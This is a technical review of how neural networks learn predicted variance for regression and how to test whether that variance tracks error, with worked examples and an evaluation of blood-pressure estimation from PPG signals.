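With the faithful loss, the variance head takes the shared features as input, but its gradients do not change them. The mean therefore gets the same updates as in a network trained on squared error alone, and if both networks start with the same weights and see the data in the same order, they end up predicting the same mean. On the UCI naval data, with the target rescaled to a standard deviation of one, the root mean square error was 0.533 with the GNLL and 0.025 with the faithful loss.

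An accurate mean did not guarantee a good variance. Stirn and colleagues count their faithful network as best or tied on likelihood for all 11 of their UCI datasets, but they exclude any network with a less accurate mean from that comparison. On the Boston housing data, the faithful network's average log-likelihood was −17.4, against −2.0 for the GNLL and −1.0 for a network with its variance fixed at one. It also scored clearly worse than the fixed variance on two other datasets. An average as low as −17.4 usually means that some predicted variances were far too small for the errors, which the faithful loss does nothing to prevent.

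The faithful method also cannot predict the mean more accurately than squared-error training does. In data on how well the gene-silencing system CRISPR-Cas13 works, β-NLL had an error of 0.272, slightly lower than the 0.279 of the faithful and squared-error networks.

The faithful network's variance head can use only features that help to predict the mean. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues tested a case where this matters in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*. The network had to estimate the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and the noise in the target depended on which digit it was. To see how much the last layer retained about the digit, they trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier identified 51% of digits from the faithful network, about the same as from a network with constant variance, and 72% from the β-NLL network with β = 0.5.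 A blood pressure network could have a similar problem if the features that reveal a loose sensor don't help to estimate pressure.

*CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise that adds a GNLL term, multiplied by 0.1, to the squared error. The term's gradients stop at the mean head but still change the shared features. The paper compares this loss with the alternatives on simulated air-pollution particles, using the same architecture throughout. With randomly chosen training samples, the GNLL, β-NLL at 0.5 and the compromise all explained about 73% of the variance in the target, and the faithful loss explained 71%. The compromise had a clearer advantage, 76% against 73% for the GNLL, when the paper's own selection rule chose samples using the predicted uncertainties. These scores measure only the accuracy of the mean.

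### Regularising both outputs

Immer and colleagues argue that the main problem is a lack of proper regularisation. They change two things. The network outputs the *natural parameters* of the Gaussian in place of the mean and variance:

η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

The mean is then −η₁/(2η₂), and the variance is −1/(2η₂). For a given recording, the GNLL is jointly convex in η₁ and η₂, so it has no false minima in those two outputs, although it can still have them in the network's weights. The gradient with respect to η₁ is μ − y, without division by the variance.

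They also set a separate weight penalty for each layer automatically, by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that a given penalty makes plausible. This average is low if the penalty is too weak, because most of those weights fit the data badly, or too strong, because none of them can fit it. The method needs no validation set and can also be used to decide when to stop training. A Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained ones, makes the calculation feasible and provides an epistemic variance to add to the predicted variance.

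Their results suggest that the regularisation helped more than the new parameters. On the digit-rotation task, automatic regularisation raised the average log-likelihood of an ordinary GNLL network from −5.56 to −5.30, and a network with natural parameters also reached −5.30. On eight UCI datasets, the ordinary parameters with automatic regularisation and epistemic variance had the best likelihood on five, and versions with natural parameters were best on the other three. The natural parameters were more stable without the epistemic variance. On the naval data, removing it reduced the ordinary network's log-likelihood from 6.4 to −10.9, while the network with natural parameters stayed at 6.7.

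Jiang and colleagues also tested natural parameters, changing only the loss or parameterisation between networks. With randomly chosen samples, the networks using natural parameters explained 66% of the variance in the target, the lowest figure in the comparison. The full method of Immer and colleagues takes a lot of computation, and for large networks it treats each layer approximately.

Wong-Toi and colleagues keep the ordinary parameters and simplify the search for penalties. According to their analysis, the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the region of good fits, so testing N values requires training N models instead of N². They compared the selected networks with β-NLL on six datasets. The selected networks' predicted spread was closer to the absolute error on five, and their mean was more accurate on three, equal on one and worse on two. On the housing data, their mean squared error was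 1.22, against 0.32 for β-NLL. The target had a variance of one before the split, so predicting a constant would have done better.

### Training the mean first

In 1994, Nix and Weigend recommended a warm-up that trains the mean with the variance held constant, before training both. A constant variance gives every recording the same weight while the mean is still poor. Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up was enough for a GNLL network to learn the sine wave, although the variance then seemed to overfit slightly. Penalizing the variance network more strongly than the mean network also worked without a warm-up, but they could not get the same result with equal penalties.

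Their statistical reason for separate penalties is that the best penalty depends on how smooth a function is, and the mean and the noise level need not be equally smooth. In another synthetic example, where noise grew away from the centre of a quadratic curve, a very strong penalty on the variance made the predicted variance constant, while a moderate one gave good estimates of both the mean and the variance. With a weaker penalty, the network raised the variance on one side of the curve and stopped fitting the mean there. With no penalty, it failed to learn the mean at all.

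After the warm-up, a developer can train both outputs together or freeze the mean and train only the variance. In theory, joint training should improve the mean, because less noisy recordings then count for more, but Sluijterman and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Stirn and colleagues object that someone has to judge when the mean has converged, and that freezing it requires separate networks, which may have to learn the same features twice. A warm-up also doesn't prevent variance collapse, because if the mean network overfits before the variance starts to train, the variance is learned from errors that are already too small.

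Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, extend this approach to three networks. They first train a mean network with a constant variance. They then train a variance network on the mean network's squared errors, r = (y − μ)², using a Gamma distribution, which is a distribution over positive values. If y is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then r follows a Gamma distribution with shape ½ and mean σ². The variance network outputs the shape α and rate λ for each input, and the predicted variance is α/λ. With α fixed at ½, this loss would equal the GNLL with a frozen mean, apart from terms that don't depend on the network. The third network is Bayesian and samples many plausible sets of weights. It relearns the mean with the variance held fixed, and its samples also provide the epistemic variance. The last two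 steps can alternate, and in their experiments one repetition was enough.

On the UCI energy data, the best version of the method had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for squared-error training and 0.78 for β-NLL. It also had the best likelihood of the methods tested on that dataset, but on the yacht data its likelihood was worse than that of a single Bayesian network trained to predict everything at once. The most direct check of the variance used simulated materials, for which repeated simulations showed the true noise. The variance network's estimates were about as close to that noise as those of β-NLL with β = 0.5.

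The method requires more computation than training one ordinary network. It also assumes that the mean network's error vanishes as the training set grows, so that the squared errors reflect only noise. If the mean network has memorised its training patients, the variance network is fitted to errors that are too small.

### Do the explanations agree?

Seitzer and colleagues and Stirn and colleagues attribute these failures to the way the variance scales the gradients, while Immer and colleagues and Wong-Toi and colleagues attribute them to inadequate regularisation. Part of this disagreement disappears when gradient neglect and variance collapse are treated as separate problems. Neglect occurred on the sine wave, where training failed to reach a much lower loss. In variance collapse, training does lower the loss, but predictions for new data get worse. Changing the gradients can therefore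 fix neglect without fixing collapse, as the faithful network's likelihood on the Boston data suggests.

Separate penalties fixed the fit to the sine wave without a new loss, which complicates the gradient explanation. But a stronger penalty on the variance network also keeps the variance from differing much across the wave, which evens out the weights, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

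These studies tested their remedies on tabular data, images, simulations, gene-silencing data and atmospheric measurements, but not on PPG, ECG or glucose recordings. Gradient neglect may be milder in blood pressure estimation than on the sine wave, because even good blood pressure estimates have sizeable errors. If predicted standard deviations range from 8 to 20 mmHg, the weights differ by a factor of about six, not 800. The factor would grow if the network memorised some patients and predicted smaller variances for them. Variance collapse is probably the greater danger for a network meant for new patients, and its developer would still need to regularise the variance when using β-NLL or the faithful loss.

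### When to stop training

Early stopping is another form of regularisation. The training program saves the weights after each pass through the data, called an epoch, and keeps those with the best score on a validation set. If the score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the predicted variance has no effect on which weights are kept. The following numbers are invented but follow the pattern of variance collapse, assuming Gaussian errors and the same predicted spread for every recording.

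| Epoch | Validation error (SD) | Predicted spread | MAE | GNLL | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 2.70 | 94% |
| 20 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 2.65 | 90% |
| 40 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 3.39 | 67% |

Stopping on MAE selects epoch 40, where the estimates are slightly better and the intervals much worse. Stopping on the GNLL selects epoch 20, which doesn't have the best coverage because the GNLL also improves as the mean becomes more accurate. A study that stops on MAE can therefore report its best accuracy with variances that have already become too small.

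Early stopping on validation likelihood can end training while the mean is still improving, and a few overconfident predictions can dominate the average loss. In a validation set of 1,000 recordings, one error of 30 mmHg with a predicted standard deviation of 3 mmHg adds 0.05 to that average, as much as the difference in loss between epochs 10 and 20. If accuracy matters most, a developer can select the mean network by MAE and then either refit the variance on patients whose recordings that network has not seen or rescale it.

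The β-NLL training loss is unsuitable as a score because its value also depends on the variance multiplier. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary GNLL and, optionally, the root mean square error. They warn that an error curve can flatten while the network is still changing. Improvements on recordings that already have small errors barely affect the average but are visible in a histogram of errors on a logarithmic scale.

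Both scores need to be computed on validation patients who are absent from the training set. If the same patients appear in both sets, the scores can fail to show that the predicted variance has become too small for new patients.

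## How do you test whether predicted variance tracks error?

A test needs the estimate μ, the predicted standard deviation σ and the reference value y for each held-out recording. Measures of how well σ tracks error average these values over many recordings in different ways, and each can give a good score to variances that would be useless for some purposes.

Eight invented recordings are enough to calculate most of the measures by hand. They are sorted by predicted standard deviation, σ. All values are in mmHg except z, which is the error divided by σ.

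| Recording | σ | Error (y − μ) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 | −11 | −2.20 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| D | 8 | −6 | −0.75 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| F | 12 | 15 | 1.25 |
| G | 15 | −9 | −0.60 |
| H | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

### Coverage and standardised errors

Coverage is the share of reference values that lie within k predicted spreads of the estimate:

coverage = (number of recordings with |y − μ| ≤ kσ) / n

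If the errors are Gaussian, the intervals should contain 68% of the values at k = 1 and 95% at k = 1.96. Here they contain six of the eight values (75%) and seven (88%), respectively. Bench and colleagues divide the observed share by the intended one, so the ideal score is 1. A score of 0.97 for a 95% interval means that it contained about 92% of the values. Bench and colleagues also report a coverage calibration error, the average squared difference between observed and intended coverage over many levels.

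Coverage counts misses but doesn't measure their size. Recording B lies 1.2 mmHg outside its 95% interval, and coverage would be the same if it lay 60 mmHg outside. Coverage can also look right when opposite faults cancel. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated Gaussian errors, then enlarged the errors by 25% where the spreads were small and shrank them by 20% where the spreads were large. Each half was visibly miscalibrated, but the observed and expected shares agreed almost perfectly over the whole set.

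The standardised error, z = (y − μ)/σ, measures the size of each error relative to the predicted standard deviation. If the predicted variances are right, the mean of z² is 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The mean of z should be close to 0, and a large departure indicates bias. In the example, the mean of z is 0.01 and the mean of z² is 1.12, so the errors are about 6% larger than the predicted standard deviations imply.

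A cruder check compares the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance. Here they are 102 and 126, which suggests that the predicted spreads are too large, whereas the mean of z² suggests that they are too small. The two checks disagree because H's variance of 400 dominates the mean variance, while B's small spread dominates the mean of z². Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, found that the checks can also conflict on real datasets from chemistry and materials science. A few very large variances or errors made the cruder check unreliable, and the mean of z² was usually more reliable.

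The mean of z² also depends on which spread belongs to which error. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), Pernot shuffled the spreads of 5,000 well-calibrated synthetic predictions. The ratio of error variance to mean predicted variance stayed at 0.98, but the variance of z jumped from 1.02 to 53.8. Pernot then replaced the spreads with a single average value plus 10% random variation. Both checks gave results close to 1, even though the new spreads contained no information about the errors.

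A histogram of z should look like a standard Gaussian for the intervals to have their intended coverage. But a different shape doesn't mean the variances are wrong. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, rejected a Gaussian shape for seven or eight of nine datasets, most of which had a variance of z close to 1.

### Calibration at each level of spread

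A *reliability diagram* tests calibration separately for small and large spreads. The researcher sorts the recordings by σ, divides them into bins of equal size, and plots each bin's root mean square error (RMSE) against its root mean variance (RMV). The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) averages the relative gaps over B bins:

ENCE = (1/B) · Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

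With two bins, recordings A to D have an RMV of 5.9 and an RMSE of 6.5, and recordings E to H have an RMV of 14.7 and an RMSE of 12.7. The gaps between RMV and RMSE are 10% and 14% of the RMV, so the ENCE is 12%. Dividing the same recordings into four pairs raises the ENCE to 34%. Two errors are too few to estimate an RMSE well, and the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps don't cancel.

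Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, showed that the ENCE of a well-calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. For Gaussian errors, the size of this effect is easy to derive. The RMSE of k errors has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2k), and the average absolute deviation is 0.80 times that. With n recordings in B bins, k is n/B, so

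ENCE of a perfect model ≈ 0.56 · √(B/n)

For 5,000 predictions, this gives 4.8% with 36 bins, close to the 5% in Pernot's simulation, and 2.5% with ten bins. If a model is badly miscalibrated in one direction, the number of bins hardly matters, because the gaps all have the same sign and their average measures a real bias.

To remove the effect of bin count, Pernot suggests calculating the ENCE for several numbers of bins (B), with at least 30 predictions per bin, then fitting a straight line against √B and extrapolating to zero. For a published set of molecular energies, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins and 1.9% after extrapolation, which is still distinguishable from zero.

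The formula also assumes independent errors, but errors from the same patient are not independent, and each patient has hundreds of recordings. The surgical data has 57,600 recordings from 144 unseen patients. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of 0.7% on this data if every error were independent, and closer to 15% if all of a patient's recordings shared one error. An ENCE of 10% could therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration or no evidence of it, depending on how strongly each patient's errors are correlated.

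Comparing ENCE values between studies requires some care. Halving every predicted spread of a calibrated model gives an ENCE of 100%, while doubling them gives only 50%, because the predicted spread is in the denominator. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* calculates ENCE from variances instead of their square roots, so the same changes would give 300% and 75%. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that ENCE can be zero even when the predicted spread is constant.

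### Scores for the whole distribution

The GNLL on held-out data, or test likelihood, has the same two terms as the training loss. In terms of z, Pernot writes its average as

average GNLL = ½ · mean of z² + mean of log σ

The z² part measures calibration, and the log σ part measures *sharpness*, meaning how small the spreads are. For the eight recordings, the two parts are 0.56 and 2.17, which add up to 2.73. With the same spreads and a mean z² of exactly 1, the total would be 2.67. Pernot notes that, for a fixed set of spreads, testing the likelihood amounts to testing the mean of z².

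The GNLL is hard to interpret by itself. Converting pressures from mmHg to kilopascals lowers it by 2.0 without changing the model. It also improves when the estimates become more accurate, even if the spreads are no more informative. Rasmussen and colleagues evaluated nine random forests, which average many decision trees, trained on 100 to 150,000 molecules. As the training set grew, the likelihood loss fell from 1.73 to 1.11 and the RMSE from 1.29 to 0.75, but the rank correlation between spread and error stayed between 0.10 and 0.14.

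The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step from 0 to 1 at the reference value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

For a Gaussian, the CRPS equals σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. The score is in mmHg, and lower values are better. As the spread approaches zero, the CRPS becomes the absolute error, so it can be compared directly with a mean absolute error. The eight recordings have an average CRPS of 5.5 mmHg and a mean absolute error of 8.5 mmHg.

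Extreme overconfidence affects the CRPS much less than the GNLL. If recording B had a spread of 1 mmHg instead of 5, its GNLL would rise from 4.0 to 60.5, but its CRPS only from 8.2 to 10.4. This keeps a few recordings from deciding a comparison, but it also means that the CRPS penalizes spreads that are too small only lightly. For a perfectly calibrated Gaussian model, halving every spread raises the average CRPS by 8%, while doubling it raises the average by 16%. The GNLL penalizes halving more than doubling.

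The *Winkler score* applies to an interval. It adds the interval's width to a penalty for any value outside:

Winkler score = 2kσ + (2/α) · max(0, |y − μ| − kσ)

Here α is the share of values the interval should miss, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05 and a penalty of 40 for each mmHg outside. Recording B scores 19.6 for the width and 48 for the miss. Moulaeifard and colleagues average the scores at the 68% and 95% levels in their blood pressure study. A single score like this doesn't show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow, so coverage should be reported with it.

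### Correlation and its ceiling

The Pearson correlation between σ and absolute error measures how closely the two follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, which reduces the influence of outliers. For the eight recordings, the Pearson correlation is 0.72 and the Spearman correlation is 0.64.

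Pernot argues that even a perfect model cannot reach a Spearman correlation of 1 between predicted variance and error. In Nix and Weigend's synthetic data, the correlation between the true noise level and error was also below 1. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), however, describes 1 as perfect agreement and higher values as better.

For Gaussian errors, we can derive the correlation of a perfect model exactly. The absolute error is σ|z|, where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of σ. The mean of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The predicted spreads have mean m and standard deviation s.

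The covariance of σ and σ|z| is 0.80s². The mean squared error is m² + s² and the mean absolute error is 0.80m, so the variance of the absolute error is m² + s² − 0.64m², or s² + 0.36m². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, and writing c for s/m, gives

r = 0.80c / √(0.36 + c²)

The correlation depends only on c, the standard deviation of the spreads divided by their mean. It is 0.25 when c is 0.2, 0.51 when c is 0.5 and 0.68 when c is 1, and it never exceeds 0.80. Simulations by Rasmussen and colleagues agree with the formula. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with correct spreads ranging from 0.5 to 1.5, and the formula gives a Pearson correlation of 0.34 for spreads distributed uniformly over that range.

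Studies have interpreted similar correlations very differently. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one that treated values from 0.2 to 0.65 as evidence of a useful error estimate, and another that treated 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the order of the uncertainties. Neither conclusion is safe without knowing how much the spreads varied, because even a perfect model with c = 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.5.

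One proposed test compares the observed correlation between predicted spread and error size with a correlation simulated from the model's own spreads. Each simulation draws an artificial error for every recording from a Gaussian with the predicted spread, then calculates the correlation over the whole set. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives the expected correlation and how much it varies by chance. For the random forests, the simulated Spearman correlation was 0.18 to 0.21, while the observed correlation was 0.10 to 0.14. Much of the apparently poor ranking was therefore due to the narrow range of predicted spreads, but that range did not explain all of it.

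The ceiling is an expected value, and a small sample can exceed it. The eight recordings have c = 0.51 and an expected correlation of 0.52, but chance can easily move the result by 0.3 in a sample this small, so a correlation of 0.72 is unremarkable. The ceiling also depends on the shape of the error distribution. For a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, a perfect model with c = 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.45, not 0.51. Pernot suggests simulating with both distributions, and found the results too different to validate a correlation when the error distribution is unknown. It also makes little sense to compare correlations between datasets, because their ceilings differ.

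*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* rejects Spearman correlation for a different reason. In its synthetic data with uneven noise, even the true distribution had a correlation of only 0.03. That figure is hard to accept, because the noise levels in those data have a c of about 0.48, for which the formula gives a correlation of 0.50. The lack of a fixed target is a better argument against relying on correlation.

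### Discarding the most uncertain recordings

A device that withholds doubtful estimates needs to know how much the error falls as it withholds more of them. The risk–coverage curve plots this directly:

risk(q) = average error of the share q of recordings with the smallest σ

The average can be the mean absolute error or the RMSE. The next table gives the RMSE for the eight recordings and two possible references for comparison. The expected RMSE is the square root of the mean predicted variance of the remaining recordings. The *oracle* discards recordings in order of their true errors, which no real device could do.

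| Share kept | Observed RMSE | Expected RMSE | Oracle RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The curve falls at first, then rises when only A and B remain, because B has a large error. The Spearman correlation of 0.64 does not reveal this problem among the most confident estimates. The same problem occurs with real data. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) reports that, on one dataset, a network that outputs a mean and a variance had above-average error on its most confident predictions.

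The *area under the sparsification error* (AUSE) is the area between the observed curve and the oracle after dividing both by the overall error. Even a perfect model does not reach zero. In the tests in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.23 with uneven noise and 0.59 with constant noise. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) proposes replacing the oracle with a curve simulated from the predicted spreads. For an RMSE curve, those simulations average to the expected RMSE in the table, whatever the shape of the error distribution. An observed curve that falls steadily shows good ranking, and one that also matches the expected values shows calibration.

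Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics*, tested only whether uncertainty ranks frames by error. Their network estimates the positions of anatomical landmarks during movement. Keeping the 10% of frames with the lowest epistemic uncertainty reduced the average error by 34%, to 16.8 mm, and the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.63. They say they don't interpret the size of the uncertainty, which is reasonable if it is only used to discard frames. The correlation isn't comparable with one for single blood pressure errors, because each frame's error is an average over many landmarks and so varies less by chance.

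### What a constant factor changes

Multiplying every σ by the same number a divides every z by a and the mean of z² by a². Coverage, ENCE, GNLL, CRPS and the Winkler score all change. The order of the recordings and c stay the same, so the correlations and the risk–coverage curve do not change.

The next table compares the eight predicted spreads with the same spreads halved and with a constant spread of 10.1 mmHg, which is the RMSE over all eight recordings.

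| Measure | Predicted | Halved | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 68% interval | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| Mean of z² | 1.12 | 4.48 | 1.00 |
| ENCE | 12% (two bins) | 96% (two bins) | 0% (one bin) |
| GNLL | 2.73 | 3.72 | 2.81 |
| CRPS (mmHg) | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Winkler score, 68% | 27.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Winkler score, 95% | 45.2 | 66.3 | 39.6 |
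| Spearman correlation | 0.64 | 0.64 | Undefined |
| RMSE with half kept (mmHg) | 6.5 | 6.5 | About 10 |

The constant spread has the best mean z² and ENCE but scores worse than the predicted spreads on GNLL, CRPS and the 68% Winkler score. It does better on the 95% Winkler score only because one of the eight recordings, B, lies just outside the interval given by its predicted spread. That one miss also puts the constant spread slightly ahead when the two Winkler levels are averaged, at 35.3 against 36.1.

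The halved spreads score worse than the constant, as they did for the clean and disturbed windows. In real data, ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* tested ensembles of GNLL-trained networks on molecular configurations with higher energies than those in training. The ensembles ranked errors on these configurations better than errors on familiar ones, but their calibration error was about four times higher with one training method and seven times higher with another.

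### Errors that an average within a bin can hide

ENCE groups recordings by predicted spread, so errors in that spread can still cancel between different kinds of patient within a bin. Suppose every recording in a bin has a predicted spread of 10 mmHg. Half come from younger patients, with an RMSE of 6 mmHg, and half from older patients, with an RMSE of 12.8 mmHg. The RMSE of the whole bin is 10 mmHg, which matches the predicted spread, but that spread is too large for the younger patients and too small for the older ones.

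Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes two kinds of calibration: *consistency*, where the mean of z² is 1 at every level of σ, and *adaptivity*, where it is 1 at every value of an input feature, such as age. Good consistency doesn't imply good adaptivity. In a set of 13,885 predicted molecular energies, the mean of z² was 0.96 overall, and calibration was good over most of the range of σ, but σ was probably too large for light molecules and slightly too small for molecules heavier than the main cluster.

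If adaptivity is poor across a feature the network could infer from the signal, such as heart rate or signal quality, the variance output has failed to learn an available pattern. If the feature is age or sex and the network receives only the pulse wave, even the best possible variance can be wrong for each group, because σ²(x) averages over everyone who produces the same wave. Adding age as an input might then help, but longer training would not.

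Even a perfect model will fail a calibration test that groups people by their true value. Suppose systolic pressures average 115 mmHg with a standard deviation of 19 mmHg, and a perfectly calibrated model predicts a standard deviation of 15.5 mmHg for everyone. If the pressures and estimates are jointly Gaussian, people whose true pressure is 160 mmHg receive an average estimate of about 130 mmHg, and their RMSE is 31 mmHg, twice the predicted standard deviation. This happens because the model draws uncertain estimates towards the average, which minimises its overall error but underestimates the highest pressures.

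That matters clinically because those are the most important patients for a blood pressure monitor to detect. But it doesn't show that the variance is wrong, because nobody knows the true value when the device makes its estimate. When Bench and colleagues split their results for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by true class, they found worse calibration within each class than overall. Some of that deterioration would occur even with perfect probabilities. Grouping by the estimate μ instead tests whether the spreads are right across the range of values a clinician will read.

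All these tests are less certain when groups are small. Pernot recommends computing a confidence interval for the mean of z² by *bootstrapping*, which recalculates the mean on many random resamples of the data. With at least 100 points per group, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but heavy-tailed errors could require 1,000 points. Even with true 95% intervals, about one in twenty well-calibrated groups will fail the test by chance.

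### A minimum set of checks

The most useful comparison is with a constant variance, which needs no extra training. A researcher keeps the network's estimates, sets every standard deviation to the RMSE on validation patients, and scores both versions on the same test patients. Because the estimates are identical, any difference in GNLL or CRPS comes from the standard deviations. If the learned variance doesn't beat the constant, then the variance, as the network outputs it, has not provided useful information about individual recordings.

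Before giving up on the learned variance, the researcher should try multiplying its spreads by a single factor, the square root of the mean z² on validation patients. For the halved spreads in the example, this factor is 2.12, and applying it lowers their GNLL from 3.72 to 2.73, below the constant's 2.81.

| Property | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Mean of z, mean of z², coverage at 68% and 95% | 0, 1 and the intended coverage |
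| Size at each level of σ | Reliability diagram, ENCE and number of bins | The diagonal, and the ENCE simulated from the model's spreads |
| Variation in σ | c, the standard deviation of σ divided by its mean | 0, the value for a constant spread |
| Order | RMSE risk–coverage curve, Spearman correlation | The curve and correlation simulated from the model's spreads |
| Whole distribution | GNLL and CRPS | A constant spread with the same estimates |
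| Groups of patients | Mean of z² by age, sex, signal quality and estimate | 1, with a confidence interval for each group |

Each result also needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues resample individual signal segments as if they were independent. Resampling whole patients, with all their recordings, would show how much the result might change with a different group of patients. For 95% coverage, 57,600 independent recordings give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With 144 patients, the standard error would be 1.8 points if either all or none of each patient's recordings fell inside their prediction intervals.

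## How well does it track error in blood pressure estimation?

Networks trained with the GNLL can predict spreads that are about the right size on average for patients outside the training data, whether the spreads are small or large. This is the best result in the evaluation by Bench and colleagues, which covers two networks and several ways of estimating uncertainty. But the networks estimated new patients' blood pressure only modestly better than a constant guess, and the evaluation doesn't directly measure how well the spreads rank readings by error.

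The smaller network is a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The larger, XResNet1d50, is much deeper. Both take ten seconds of PPG as input and output a mean and a variance for systolic pressure and for diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between heartbeats.

The researchers tested each design as a single network trained with the GNLL and a penalty on large weights, as a network with Monte Carlo dropout, and as an ensemble of five networks. The dropout version switches off 5% of its units at random and makes 50 predictions per recording. Bench and colleagues reported the same figures for all of these in their 2025 preprint and the journal version.

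### Single networks, dropout and ensembles

The table gives the systolic results before recalibration. Coverage is the share of readings that fall inside each interval, and the targets are 68.3% and 95.4%.

| Test patients | Network | Version | MAE (mmHg) | Within one spread | Within two spreads | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Smaller | Single | 10.53 | 65.5% | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| Seen | Smaller | Dropout | 10.25 | 66.4% | 93.8% | 0.085 |
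| Seen | Smaller | Ensemble | 10.25 | 70.0% | 95.6% | 0.025 |
| Seen | Larger | Single | 9.28 | 65.5% | 92.8% | 0.133 |
| Seen | Larger | Dropout | 8.38 | 74.1% | 96.2% | 0.062 |
| Seen | Larger | Ensemble | 8.64 | 75.6% | 96.9% | 0.103 |
| Unseen | Smaller | Single | 12.44 | 68.1% | 96.4% | 0.046 |
| Unseen | Smaller | Dropout | 12.43 | 67.0% | 95.2% | 0.053 |
| Unseen | Smaller | Ensemble | 12.37 | 67.6% | 95.8% | 0.045 |
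| Unseen | Larger | Single | 12.41 | 64.9% | 94.1% | 0.109 |
| Unseen | Larger | Dropout | 12.54 | 67.4% | 95.5% | 0.058 |
| Unseen | Larger | Ensemble | 12.32 | 68.3% | 95.9% | 0.041 |

On unseen patients, all six versions had a mean absolute error close to 12.4 mmHg, compared with 14.87 mmHg for always predicting the median pressure of the training set. Using a larger network or averaging several networks made little difference to accuracy on these patients, although both helped on seen patients.

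On new patients, the predicted variance degraded less than the accuracy did. Even the worst version, the larger network alone, had 94.1% of readings within two predicted standard deviations. Variance collapse would have left far more readings outside that range. The larger network's predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, but an ensemble corrected this and lowered the ENCE from 0.109 to 0.041. The smaller network gained almost nothing from an ensemble because it was already well calibrated. Diastolic results were similar, with the larger network's ENCE at 0.077 alone, 0.034 as an ensemble and 0.027 with dropout.

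These differences are less certain than the 57,600 test recordings might suggest. With the 15 bins the preprint gives for its binned measures, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ENCE anywhere from about 0.009 to 0.18, depending on how similar the errors and spreads are within each patient's recordings. When Bench and colleagues averaged the systolic and diastolic ENCE, the two ensembles and the larger dropout network had the lowest averages on unseen patients, and the differences among these three were not statistically significant.

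Calibration was often better on unseen patients than on seen ones. The smaller network alone had an ENCE of 0.102 on seen patients and 0.046 on unseen ones. Early stopping may explain part of the difference. If the validation patients are new, validation error stops improving before the network has memorised much, so the variance it has learned still reflects errors of a realistic size. Training can continue for longer when the validation set contains familiar patients, and the training errors can then shrink further below the test errors.

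The Gaussian loss also did about as well as *quantile regression*, which doesn't assume a Gaussian during training. In quantile regression, a network learns the values below which given shares of the reference pressures should fall. On unseen patients, the larger network trained this way had a systolic ENCE of 0.099 or 0.079, depending on which pair of quantiles the researchers converted into a spread. The smaller network had an ENCE of 0.059 or 0.067, slightly worse than the single GNLL network.

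### Where the uncertainty comes from

The larger network's ensemble gave spreads that were too wide for seen patients, since an interval meant to hold 68.3% of readings held 75.6%. This fits the double counting that can occur on familiar recordings. Averaging the networks lowered the MAE from 9.28 to 8.64 mmHg, while adding their disagreement raised the combined variance.

On unseen patients, averaging the five networks' estimates lowered the MAE only from 12.41 to 12.32 mmHg. If the single network is typical of the five, their estimates must have been close together, so their disagreement could have added very little variance.

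Figures for dropout point the same way. They come from *Report on validating the uncertainties* (2026) by QUMPHY, a European measurement-science project that includes Bench and several co-authors. The networks in the report had almost exactly the same errors as the dropout versions in the table. Their total variance combined the variance output with the disagreement between dropout predictions. On seen patients, the variance output contributed 97% of the total for the smaller network and 93% for the larger. On unseen patients, its share rounded to 100% for both.

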